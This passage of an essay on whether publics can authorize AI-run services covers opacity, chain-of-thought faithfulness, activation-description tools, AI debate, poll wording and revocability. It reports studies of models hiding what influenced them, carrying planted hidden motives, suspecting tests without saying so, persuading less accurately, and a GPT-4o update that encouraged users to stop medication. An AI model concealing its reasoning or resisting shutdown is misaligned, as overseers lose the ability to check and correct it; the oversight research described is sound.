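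Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, also treats opacity as a defect of legitimacy, but uses the term in Weber's descriptive sense, to mean people's belief that power is rightful. When people cannot tell why a system acted, even its accurate decisions seem arbitrary. Abiri adopts an argument by Ludvig Beckman and colleagues (2024) that a public decision fails a basic democratic test unless officials can connect it to the relevant facts and rules in a way accessible to the people it affects. Machine learning makes this difficult because it works from statistical resemblance. If a city fined a household for wasting water because similar households tend to waste it, the city would have given no reason based on that household's own conduct, even if the guess was right.

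Abiri accepts substitutes for explanation when nobody can explain each of a system's decisions. An authority could publish stable principles for the system, send a short letter of reasons when a decision has serious consequences, and let people contest the result before an impartial reviewer. Abiri also wants public bodies, not companies, to write the rules that important AI models follow. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts, may improve how Meta uses its power over speech, but it can't justify Meta having that power.

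These proposals are sensible, but Abiri's descriptive standard leaves a gap. Abiri cites research in which the outward forms of law, without rights or independent courts, made Chinese respondents see even online censorship as more legitimate. An AI could send every household a courteous letter explaining the reasons for a decision, and the letters could raise public confidence even if those reasons were false.

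### Officials are opaque too

Human officials can't see into their own minds either. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons. A judge might be equally unaware of what swayed a verdict, and courts do not examine judges' brains to find out.

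Lazar rejects this bleak view of human reasoning, and replies that legitimacy does not depend on officials' private motives anyway. A court can show which procedure it followed, what evidence it admitted, what rationale it gave and who had the authority to decide. Lazar thinks AI systems could in principle meet the same demands with existing technology.

This reply also helps the defenders of AI. If citizens don't need to see into a judge's mind, they don't need to see into a network either, provided its owner keeps equally good records. However, people have much less experience of how networks go wrong than of how judges do, through prejudice, haste or friendship, and courts have rules against each of these failings. A biased judge affects one courtroom, while the owner of COMPAS can influence decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by changing one program. An appeal to a higher court also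 puts the case before a different mind, which an appeal to another copy of the same model would not do.

### A model's account of its own reasoning

The easiest way to get an explanation from an AI is to ask for one. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model produces the text a piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so the writing can help the model reach its answer, as working on paper helps a person do a sum.

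An AI model's explanation of its answer can differ from what happens inside the network. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers traced the way one of Anthropic's models added 36 and 59. Part of the network calculated, while another part drew on something like a memorized table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one. That explanation justifies the answer, because the method works and gives 95, but it leaves out the memorized part of the mechanism.

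In the best-known test, from 2025, Chen and colleagues added a hint suggesting an answer to each question. When the hint influenced the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Both models are now old, and Barez and colleagues note other researchers' warning that such tests can make written reasoning look less faithful to how the model reached its answer than it is. A model may also need its written steps more when a problem is hard. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, but also that models sometimes keep writing long after settling on an answer.

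Another test is more directly relevant to public decisions because it concerns arguments for opposite conclusions. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), eight models answered factual questions, 200 in all, for which they had to choose between a document and what they had learned in training. When a model reached opposite answers to the same question, the two pieces of reasoning were 96 percent as similar as pieces that supported the same answer. A reader would have learned little from them about why the model chose one answer over the other. The models' expressions of confidence were more informative than their arguments.

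Researchers often rely on a model's written reasoning even though it may not show how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues looked at 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought and found that 21.7 percent based a method or a safety claim on the assumption that this text reveals the model's actual reasoning, including 14 of the 35 medical papers. An AI model sorted the papers, so these counts also depend partly on an AI's reading. Barez and colleagues recommend that people keep using written reasoning to communicate with models and monitor them, but test it before treating it as an explanation. Without such tests, a reader has to trust that the text includes everything that affected the answer.

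### Descriptions of a network's activity

Between reading a question and answering it, a model represents what it has read as long lists of numbers, called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a way to turn activations into English, using copies of the same model:

1. Researchers record the activations of the model they want to study.
2. A second copy takes in the activations and writes a short description of them.
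3. A third copy reads only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers.
4. Training rewards the copies when the reproduction comes close to the original.

To test the method, researchers gave a model a hidden motive that drove dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An auditor then tried to discover the motive without seeing the training data behind it. Without the descriptions, the auditor succeeded in less than 3 percent of attempts, even with other tools. With them, it succeeded in 12 to 15 percent, so it still missed the motive in most attempts.

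The descriptions can contain things a model keeps out of its answers. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports on twelve models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14 to 27 percent of the positions in the text. A common objection to such methods is that the describing model may just be rewriting the text the network was processing, which would tell us nothing about the network.

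Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to how the training defines success. A good reproduction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activations, but doesn't show that the description is true. A librarian might find the right book from "the blue book with the torn cover", which reveals nothing about its contents. Anthropic's researchers have partly answered this objection with interventions. When a model was about to rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the word in the description to "mouse", fed the resulting change in the activations back into the model, and got "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a causal connection, but deny that they establish whether the activations encode a belief, an instruction or something else.

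Later work has improved the descriptions without settling this. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested them on Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model. The model was usually better at guessing the native language of an essay's author when given descriptions of its own activity than when given the essay, so the descriptions brought out information it could not otherwise report. A short extra round of training, in which another AI penalized false claims, made the descriptions more accurate. When Bazzani and Mossing applied the penalty throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer false claims mainly because they became vague.

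When an explanation is meant to justify a decision, people most need to know what made the difference, and the descriptions are weakest there. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested this by editing the text a model had received and checking whether its behaviour changed. Three tools that read activations, including this one, were no more help in predicting the result than the conversation alone. When an edit did change the behaviour, the descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6 percent of cases. A listener therefore has to trust both that the description is accurate and that what it mentions influenced the decision.

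### Two models and a lay judge

A person who can't tell whether an explanation is right may still be able to tell who wins an argument about it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI models debate a question before a human judge. Each model argues for a different answer and attacks the other's weakest claim, so that the dispute narrows to a point small enough for the judge to check. The proposal assumes that lies are harder to defend than to expose. If one model said the water system had lowered the pressure because of a failing pump, for example, its opponent could refer the judge to the pump's maintenance log.

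Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using models much weaker than today's. Human judges who had not read a story answered questions about it correctly 88 percent of the time after a debate between models that had read it, compared with 60 percent without help. Weaker AI models acting as judges were right 76 percent of the time after a debate and 48 percent without help.

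The experiment's design favoured debate, because the debaters could quote the story and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. An AI-run system may have no comparable text to quote. In a study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues the same year, which used AI judges, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed on other tasks. A dishonest debater can also build an argument so long that its opponent knows something is wrong but cannot find the mistake. Judges still have to trust that the honest side can find the flaw and show it to them in terms they understand.

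### Persuasive explanations

An explanation can also succeed by being persuasive, and AI models are good at persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), almost 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 models. Extra training increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered less. The models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

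Accurate arguments can also persuade people. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged all but one true.

Khan and colleagues found that making debaters more persuasive helped judges find the truth, whereas in Hackenburg's experiments making chatbots more persuasive made them less accurate. The presence of an opponent may explain the difference. An opponent can expose a debater who invents facts, but in a private conversation nobody contradicts the chatbot. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, a city that let residents ask its water system for an explanation should also let them put the same question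 to a model whose job is to find fault with the answer.

### A proof nobody has to follow

Mathematicians can check an AI's work without relying on persuasion. A proof checker such as Lean takes a theorem written in a formal language and a proof broken into tiny steps. A small program at its core tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules and rejects the whole proof if any step fails.

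In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026), Andreas Maier reports on an AI-generated proof that OpenAI released that month. The proof is about multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The method taught at school takes n³ multiplications for two square tables with n rows, or a billion when n is 1,000. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. OpenAI's model proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, so the number of multiplications grows roughly as n^2.25. For 1,000 rows that is about 5.6 million, ignoring constant factors that may be large.

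The result is that a method this fast exists and that no faster one does. OpenAI published the method in October, and outside researchers have since proved the first claim again. The second claim covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, so testing could not establish it, and many researchers had expected an exponent of 2. But Maier reports that the exponent is formalized in Lean, so a doubter can run the checker instead of asking an expert.

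Someone who relies on the checker still trusts its core program, which is short enough for people to examine, and trusts that the formal theorem means the same as the English sentence. To confirm that the two match, a mathematician has to read the definitions but not the proof. Nobody has to trust OpenAI or its model. Hardwig held that a sound chain of trust ends with a person who has the evidence, but this one ends with a program that anyone can run.

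People can therefore be certain of a result without understanding why it is true. That is enough for an engineer deciding whether to keep looking for a faster method, but not for many mathematicians. In September 2026 Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Citizens have a practical reason to want understanding too, because a good policy, unlike a theorem, can become a bad one when circumstances change. People who never knew why the policy was good will not know which changes to watch for.

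A proof checker can't verify most public decisions, because nobody can state them as theorems. Whether a city's water supply is safe enough, for example, depends on the condition of the pipes and on how much risk people will accept. But some parts of the problem can be proved. If an AI controlled the supply, engineers could place a simple program between it and the valves, and prove that the program never lets a hospital's water pressure fall below a set level as long as the sensors read correctly. The council could then debate that level in public, and residents would not have to take the AI's word that it respects the limit.

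### The interested explainer

The worry about explanations that only AI can give can be put as an argument:

1. A public can authorize a system only if citizens can assess the reasons for what it does.
2. If no human can follow the system, only the system itself can supply those reasons.
3. A party's word about itself is not independent evidence.
4. So citizens cannot assess the reasons, and cannot authorize the system.

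The argument does not depend on an AI wanting anything, because the AI's owner profits when the public approves of it, and training may reward explanations that satisfy people whether or not they are true.

One objection to the first premise is that many people would prefer a drug that works for unknown reasons to a less effective one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that medicine is unusual because researchers can measure a treatment's results in trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. By contrast, when a judge detains a defendant because a program predicted a new offence, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have committed it.

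A water supply is closer to medicine, because laboratories can measure what comes out of the tap. The premise is therefore too strong for systems whose results people can measure, and most convincing for systems that judge people. Even for water, good average results could hide the fact that the system always cuts the pressure in the same poor district, so somebody has to check whom the failures affect.

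The second premise is true of mechanisms but mostly false of justifications. In the water case, people could answer five of Lazar's six questions from published rules, records and repeated trials. Without asking the AI, an engineer can test whether the system favours rich districts by changing the district, keeping the pipes the same and seeing whether the decision changes. But engineers can only try the changes they think of, and a system that recognizes a trial may behave differently in it. In 16 percent of runs of one safety exercise, Anthropic's descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected a test, although its written output never mentioned the suspicion.

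As for the third premise, a party's word can point to evidence that others can check, so people may easily confirm an explanation they could not have discovered themselves. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. AI-written descriptions suggested that it was treating an English-speaking user as a Russian, which led researchers to faulty training data with translated questions but untranslated answers. Once they had found the data, they no longer depended on the descriptions. Likewise, if an AI attributes a problem to a vibrating valve, a plumber can check by touching the valve.

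The argument is strongest where an explanation points to something no person could inspect, such as a faint pattern across thousands of readings. Defenders of AI could then propose having several rival models check one another, which would catch most false explanations if the models made different mistakes. But models that learned from the same texts may share an error, and then their agreement is no better evidence than agreement among experts who all rely on the same company memo.

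Rival models would also need access to the system, which its owner may refuse, just as companies restrict outside evaluators. The rival models' owners may compete for customers but share an interest in public confidence in AI. When the rival models disagree, people must, like the lay judge, choose between explanations they can't evaluate themselves.

Humans can, however, measure how good the rivals are without understanding the system being checked. They can plant false explanations or hidden faults and count how many the rivals find. Anthropic's test with the chocolate recipes worked this way, and a success rate of 12 to 15 percent would be far too low for a water supply. A city could set a pass mark, repeat the test with new faults every few months, and publish the results. Even a high score would be evidence only about the kinds of faults people know how to plant.

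A public could authorize an AI-run system if citizens had set its rules, could test whether it followed them, and could either measure its results or confirm its explanations. They would have good reason to refuse permission if the only assurances about the system came from the system itself or from untested models.

They could also stop a system they did not understand. Rost observes that a regulator can order a shutdown without knowing anything about the system's internal design. The water will keep flowing afterwards only if someone else can still run the pumps.

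## Whether the public has been asked about AI, and could still refuse

AI already makes or prepares routine decisions in some public services. Officials and companies approved these uses, mostly without a vote on AI itself. The public may still be able to refuse them, but that depends on whether the services can run without AI.

### A battery and a health insurer

The Hornsdale battery in South Australia earns money by buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. Tesla, which built the battery, supplies software that forecasts prices and places bids automatically, partly using machine learning. The market operator's more conventional program then accepts or rejects the bids, and human controllers can step in.

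The state government chose Tesla and the battery's owner, Neoen, by tender in 2017. It reserved most of the battery's power for keeping the grid stable and let Neoen trade with the rest. Elected politicians therefore approved the battery, but letting software do the trading was a business decision that needed no public vote.

In January 2026, Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to review requests for certain treatments. The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves. A licensed clinician must make any refusal, so the trial is nearly, but not fully, AI-run. The agency in charge of Medicare approved the trial under a 2010 law that lets it test new ways of paying for care without asking Congress again. Congress delegated that power and can still change the law, and voters can elect a different Congress.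 But probably few of the legislators who passed the law were thinking of AI.

### What pollsters have asked

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI many times in 2026, and how they worded the questions affects what the answers mean. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) asked about the pace of development, but only Pew reported a "not sure" group. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked what companies should do about it. The University of Southern California's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) covers regulation, and CBS News (2026) asked whether AI would "increase, decrease, or not have any impact on" the number of jobs.

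| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | Pace of AI | Too quick 63%, about right 19%, too slow 2%, not sure 16% |
| CBS News, May | Number of jobs | Decrease 65%, increase 18%, no effect 17% |
| Labow, September | Pace of AI | Too quick 64%, about right 25%, too slow 8% |
| Quinnipiac University, September | What AI companies should do, with four options | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |
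| Quinnipiac University, September | Independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| University of Southern California, October | Government regulation of AI | Too little 76% |

Poll answers about the pace of AI development agree well. When Quinnipiac asked what companies should do, 77 percent wanted them to stop or slow down, and 70 percent did not choose to stop. A campaigner could accurately report the first figure, and a company the second. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

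Nobody in these polls received a proposal with terms, heard the case on each side, or made a binding decision. The polls are good evidence that most Americans dislike the way AI is developing, but they have no power to authorize or forbid it, and they don't measure what people in other countries would permit.

### "Strong public buy-in"

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, and calls for a ban on developing it until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that doing so will be safe and controllable. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories as different as Steve Bannon, who advised Donald Trump,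 and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama.

"Buy-in" could mean either acceptance or public authorization, and the statement includes no way to measure it. If a favourable poll were enough, companies could try to meet the condition with advertising or persuasive chatbots. Authorization would need a procedure, and somebody would have to decide which countries' publics take part. The vagueness probably helped people who agree on little else to sign the same statement, but a government that adopted it would have to settle these questions.

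The institute's own poll shows how easily people overstate public opinion. Only 5 percent of the Americans it surveyed supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the other 95 percent presumably included people who were undecided or wanted development under stricter rules. The more direct figure is the 64 percent who thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

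The same poll also covered who should decide about advanced AI (Future of Life Institute, 2025). International scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations ranked highest, followed by AI companies in fourth place. Respondents seem to have wanted to delegate the decision to experts. But scientific organizations are not usually answerable to voters, so letting them make the final decision could amount to guardianship.

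### An election and a bill

A month before the American midterm elections of November 2026, a poll reported by Labow found that 23 percent of voters trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. Days before the vote, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of voters in another survey opposed companies building superintelligence.

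The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. But the publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, some of them about data centres. The result gives the new Congress the power to regulate AI but doesn't show which rules voters want.

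In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the bill would ban programs that outthink humans and can prevent people from switching them off. Developers would also have to pause work on "advanced" AI until a new federal regulator was in place to set safety rules. The polling firm Data for Progress found that more than two-thirds of likely voters agreed with the proposal, but because it combined a ban and a pause, the figure doesn't measure support for either one alone.

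The bill also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits, and the libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that it would criminalize AI that people already use. A legislature has to resolve this kind of dispute about terms, which polls leave out. A recorded vote on the bill would bring Americans closer to a public decision than any poll has. But rejecting a ban would not amount to authorizing superintelligence, because it would permit the technology without setting any conditions.

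### "Who elected you?"

In November 2025, Anderson Cooper interviewed Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on the television programme 60 Minutes. Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and people were making such important decisions about AI. When Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg 2026, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*). He gave this as a reason to regulate companies like his own.

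The argument resumed a year later, when the news site Axios reported on 25 November 2026 that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will". According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Axios stood by its report.

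Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction holds for a drug, which regulators can test before patients take it. It holds less well for an insurer or a water company, where completing the task means deciding who gets treatment or whose water pressure drops. A society could hand over many such tasks, each for good reasons, and find that AI governed much of daily life although nobody had proposed it.

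The journalist Garrison Lovely replied the same day in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026). He argued that any legitimate process for so powerful a technology would start by asking whether to build it, whereas AI companies ask only how people would like it adjusted. Lovely also pointed out that the most important decisions might come before government oversight does. Amodei had told CBS in September that a combination of democratic governments might jointly oversee the technology, but that this "would be the work of years". Amodei has also written that AI as capable as "a country of geniuses" could arrive as early as 2027.

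Lovely compared Amodei to an entrepreneur who had invented nuclear weapons and was merely open to letting governments have a say in their use. The analogy is persuasive against private ownership, since hardly anyone would accept a privately owned nuclear bomb. It doesn't support the complaint that the public had no vote, because the American government built the real bomb in secret. Lovely also predicted that no public would vote to build AI that replaces its labour. That may be right, but nobody has put the question to a vote, and fewer than a third of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop.

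Amodei has critics on the other side too. Reason (2025) objected to the 60 Minutes interview, arguing that regulation would favour rich companies such as Anthropic, which can afford to comply. Bolt (2026) defended Amodei in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, published on the conservative site Townhall. Amodei had admitted that no one elected him, and Bolt argued that this was acceptable.

### Customers and legislators

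Voters didn't elect the people who developed the car or the telephone. In a free society, people can usually build and sell things without asking everyone first, and governments make rules when problems appear. On this view, the public can refuse AI in two ways. Customers can decline to buy it, though many have chosen to use it. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 51 percent of Americans had used AI to research topics they were curious about, up from 37 percent a year earlier. Elected governments can also restrict it, and Rogelberg counted 38 American states that had adopted AI transparency or safety measures by February.

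Using a chatbot, like using electricity, doesn't show that a customer approves of how the company runs its business, let alone of its plans for superintelligence. In the University of Southern California's survey, 73 percent of daily AI users thought the government did too little to regulate AI. Gallup (2026) found that only 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, slightly fewer than in 2025, even though businesses were using it more. People who have never used a chatbot would also face the consequences if an AI system caused a disaster.

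The freedom to build without permission has always excluded things that seriously endanger others. Heads of AI companies have said their products might be that dangerous. Castro quotes Altman telling the UN Security Council in September that AI systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control". It is hard for a company to warn of such a danger and also claim the same freedom as one selling a new telephone.

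The argument from elected governments is better, because legislators can act at any time and have mostly chosen to let AI companies proceed. But their silence only partly meets Simmons's conditions for consent. When they have a bill to consider, they know there is a question and have time to answer it. Objecting is harder, because party leaders can keep a bill from reaching a vote and a president can veto one that passes.

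Markets and elections therefore provide reasonable permission for AI that customers can stop using and that existing courts and regulators can control. They provide much less for systems nobody can opt out of, and hardly any for superintelligence.

### Permission that people can take back

Revocability is the public's practical ability to withdraw permission for a technology and have that technology stopped or changed. A legal right to withdraw permission is not enough if using it would immediately cut off an essential service, such as electricity.

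Being able to withdraw permission matters more when people understand little beforehand, because they can learn from the results instead. Suppose a city expects an AI-run service to bring 10 million dollars in benefits a year if it works well and do 20 million dollars of damage a year if it works badly. Over ten years, the city would gain 100 million or lose 200 million. If p is the probability that the service works well, permanent permission is worth giving only if 100p is greater than 200(1 − p), so p must be above two-thirds.

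If the city can stop a bad system after one year, it risks losing 20 million instead of 200 million, so p only has to be above about 17 percent. If stopping costs another 50 million because the city has to hire and train staff again, p has to be above about 41 percent. So when stopping is cheap, people can reasonably try a system they are quite unsure about.

The calculation assumes that the damage appears within the year, that somebody notices it and that the city can survive it. Nuclear weapons don't meet these conditions, because nobody can take back a launch. Superintelligence wouldn't meet them either if it could resist being switched off. Voters seem to understand that being able to stop a technology matters. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, they said that companies should build the most powerful systems only if people can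 shut them down and keep them under control.

### Three countries and their reactors

Austria had finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, before voters had a say. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky called a referendum on whether to open the plant, and on 5 November 1978, 50.5 percent voted against, a margin of about 30,000 out of 3.2 million votes. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month, and the plant has never produced electricity.

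Some people may have voted against Kreisky rather than the plant, because he had hinted that he might resign if he lost. He stayed, and easily won the next election. Refusing was expensive, since the plant had cost more than 5 billion schillings and a coal-fired station later opened nearby. But Austria could still refuse, because no household depended on the plant and no fuel had become dangerous waste.

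Sweden asked its voters later, when six reactors were already running. In March 1980 they chose between three options, all of which would eventually end nuclear power. Two of the options, which together won 58 percent of the vote, let the country finish and use twelve reactors first. Parliament then set 2010 as the deadline for the phase-out. By that year Sweden had closed only two reactors and got nearly 40 percent of its electricity from the other ten. Parliament then voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace those ten with new ones.

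Swedish voters might have wanted this by then, as concern about climate change had grown. But the permission had become much harder to withdraw over the thirty years because the country kept using the reactors without building enough to replace them.

Germany gave up nuclear power while it still depended on it. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, parliament set a closing date for each reactor. The last three shut in April 2023, three and a half months late because of a gas shortage. The government had agreed to pay the energy companies about 2.4 billion euros in compensation. Critics argue that Germany should have closed its coal plants first. Whether or not they are right, a country can give up a technology it relies on if it does so in stages and pays for the change.

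### What would make AI hard to withdraw

People lose skills they no longer use. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without it, they found growths in 22 percent of patients, down from 28 percent before the clinics introduced AI. The study was not randomized, so a heavier workload or different patients could explain some of the drop. But if the effect is real, a hospital that stopped using AI would have doctors who were worse at finding growths than before it started, at least for a while.

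Users also become dependent. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how complaints spread online until the company reversed the update about a week later. That August OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT to make way for a newer model, and so many users protested that it soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Undoing a recent change was easier than taking away something people were used to. It would be harder still for a city to remove an AI system that its hospitals, pumps and traffic lights all relied on.

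Speed is another obstacle. The Iberian grid collapsed too fast for its operators to act. If AI made a mistake at that speed, neither a public vote nor even an alert engineer could stop it in time, so engineers would have to build in the limits beforehand. Castro reports that Amodei has a similar worry that if AI develops new AI without enough supervision, its abilities could advance faster than people can adapt.

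Competition between states could stop a government from withdrawing even when it has the staff and the time. Austria's refusal of nuclear power did not make its neighbours' reactors more dangerous to it, but a government that switched off AI in its armed forces might fear that a rival would keep using it. It might raise the same concern about its AI companies, which supply the armed forces and much of the economy. This is another stag hunt if every government would prefer that they all stop, but the problem is harder if some would rather win the competition.

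Most AI-run public services aren't part of a rivalry between countries. No foreign power gains much if a city goes back to running its water supply without AI, so officials who cite competition with China as a reason to keep the AI should have to explain the connection.

### Keeping the exit open

Expiry dates force a government to decide again. The Medicare trial, for example, will end after six years unless somebody chooses to continue it. A date achieves little if it is thirty years away and nobody prepares for it, as happened in Sweden. Even shorter limits can become a formality. The US Congress put expiry dates on some surveillance powers in 2001 and renewed them several times before letting a few lapse in 2020. A better rule would require a service that uses AI to run without it for a few days before each renewal, so that legislators knew they had a choice. Companies already invest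 in mines and television stations on fixed-term licences, which weakens the objection they may raise that they can't invest under a permission that might end.

Staged permission begins with limited use. California required companies to test driverless cars with a human at the wheel, then without one, and to get further permits before carrying paying passengers. In August 2023 the state's utilities commission voted 3–1 to let two companies, Cruise and Waymo, charge fares in San Francisco at any hour, despite objections from city officials. In October a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the state's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits and said the company had misrepresented safety information. The suspension barely inconvenienced San Franciscans, who could still call a Waymo or a taxi with a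 driver. They could also see why the suspension was justified without understanding the cars' software.

Small trials can miss rare disasters. If a system runs for 300 days without a serious failure, a city can be 95 percent confident only that such failures happen on fewer than about one day in a hundred. A water supply needs more assurance than that. Longer trials provide it but delay the benefits, and if the technology saves lives, more people could die in the meantime.

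Manual fallback means keeping people and equipment that can do the job without AI. In December 2015, hackers took over control-room computers in western Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Technicians drove to the substations and restored the power by hand within hours. Restoring power on a fully automated grid might have taken much longer.

A city would have to pay skilled people to practise work that a machine normally does, but the expense may be justified. In the earlier example, stopping the service cost 50 million dollars because the city had to rebuild its workforce. If the city thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it will have to stop, avoiding that cost is worth up to 15 million. It might spend less by keeping a small team that trains others. An institution can also revive a skill, but only while someone still knows it well enough to teach. The US Naval Academy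 resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015 out of concern that satellite navigation might fail.

Public reporting of harms would help people know when to back out. Dai and colleagues propose that people affected by a particular AI system report bad experiences with it, that an administrator combine the reports over time, and that certain patterns lead to action. They base this on the American system for reporting vaccine side effects, in which officials investigate when the rate of reports is higher than normal. They know of no mainstream equivalent for AI. Existing databases mostly collect news stories about many different systems, and complaints on social media draw attention to funny or shocking failures and miss those that affect only a few people.

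Such reports don't require anyone to understand the AI. Suppose the residents of each district in a city normally make 20 complaints a month about water pressure. Chance alone would produce 35 or more in a given district about once in 670 months, so a month with that many would be worth investigating. A city that watched 50 districts this way would get about one false alarm a year, which seems acceptable.

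The number of reports would be misleading if residents of a poor district had given up complaining or campaigners flooded the system with false reports. A patient who doesn't know that AI reviewed her treatment can't report it, so services would have to tell people when they use AI. Dai and colleagues would let the company, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body administer the system. For a public service, the administrator should be an outside body that can order changes, because a company that collected complaints about its own product could ignore them.

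All these precautions take time and money, and a country that adopted them for its most advanced AI might fall behind one that didn't. This is a serious objection for that kind of AI, and governments could answer it fully only by agreeing on limits with their rivals. But a government that says it could never risk stopping has admitted that its permission is permanent, and voters should demand stronger evidence for that than for a permission that could be withdrawn.
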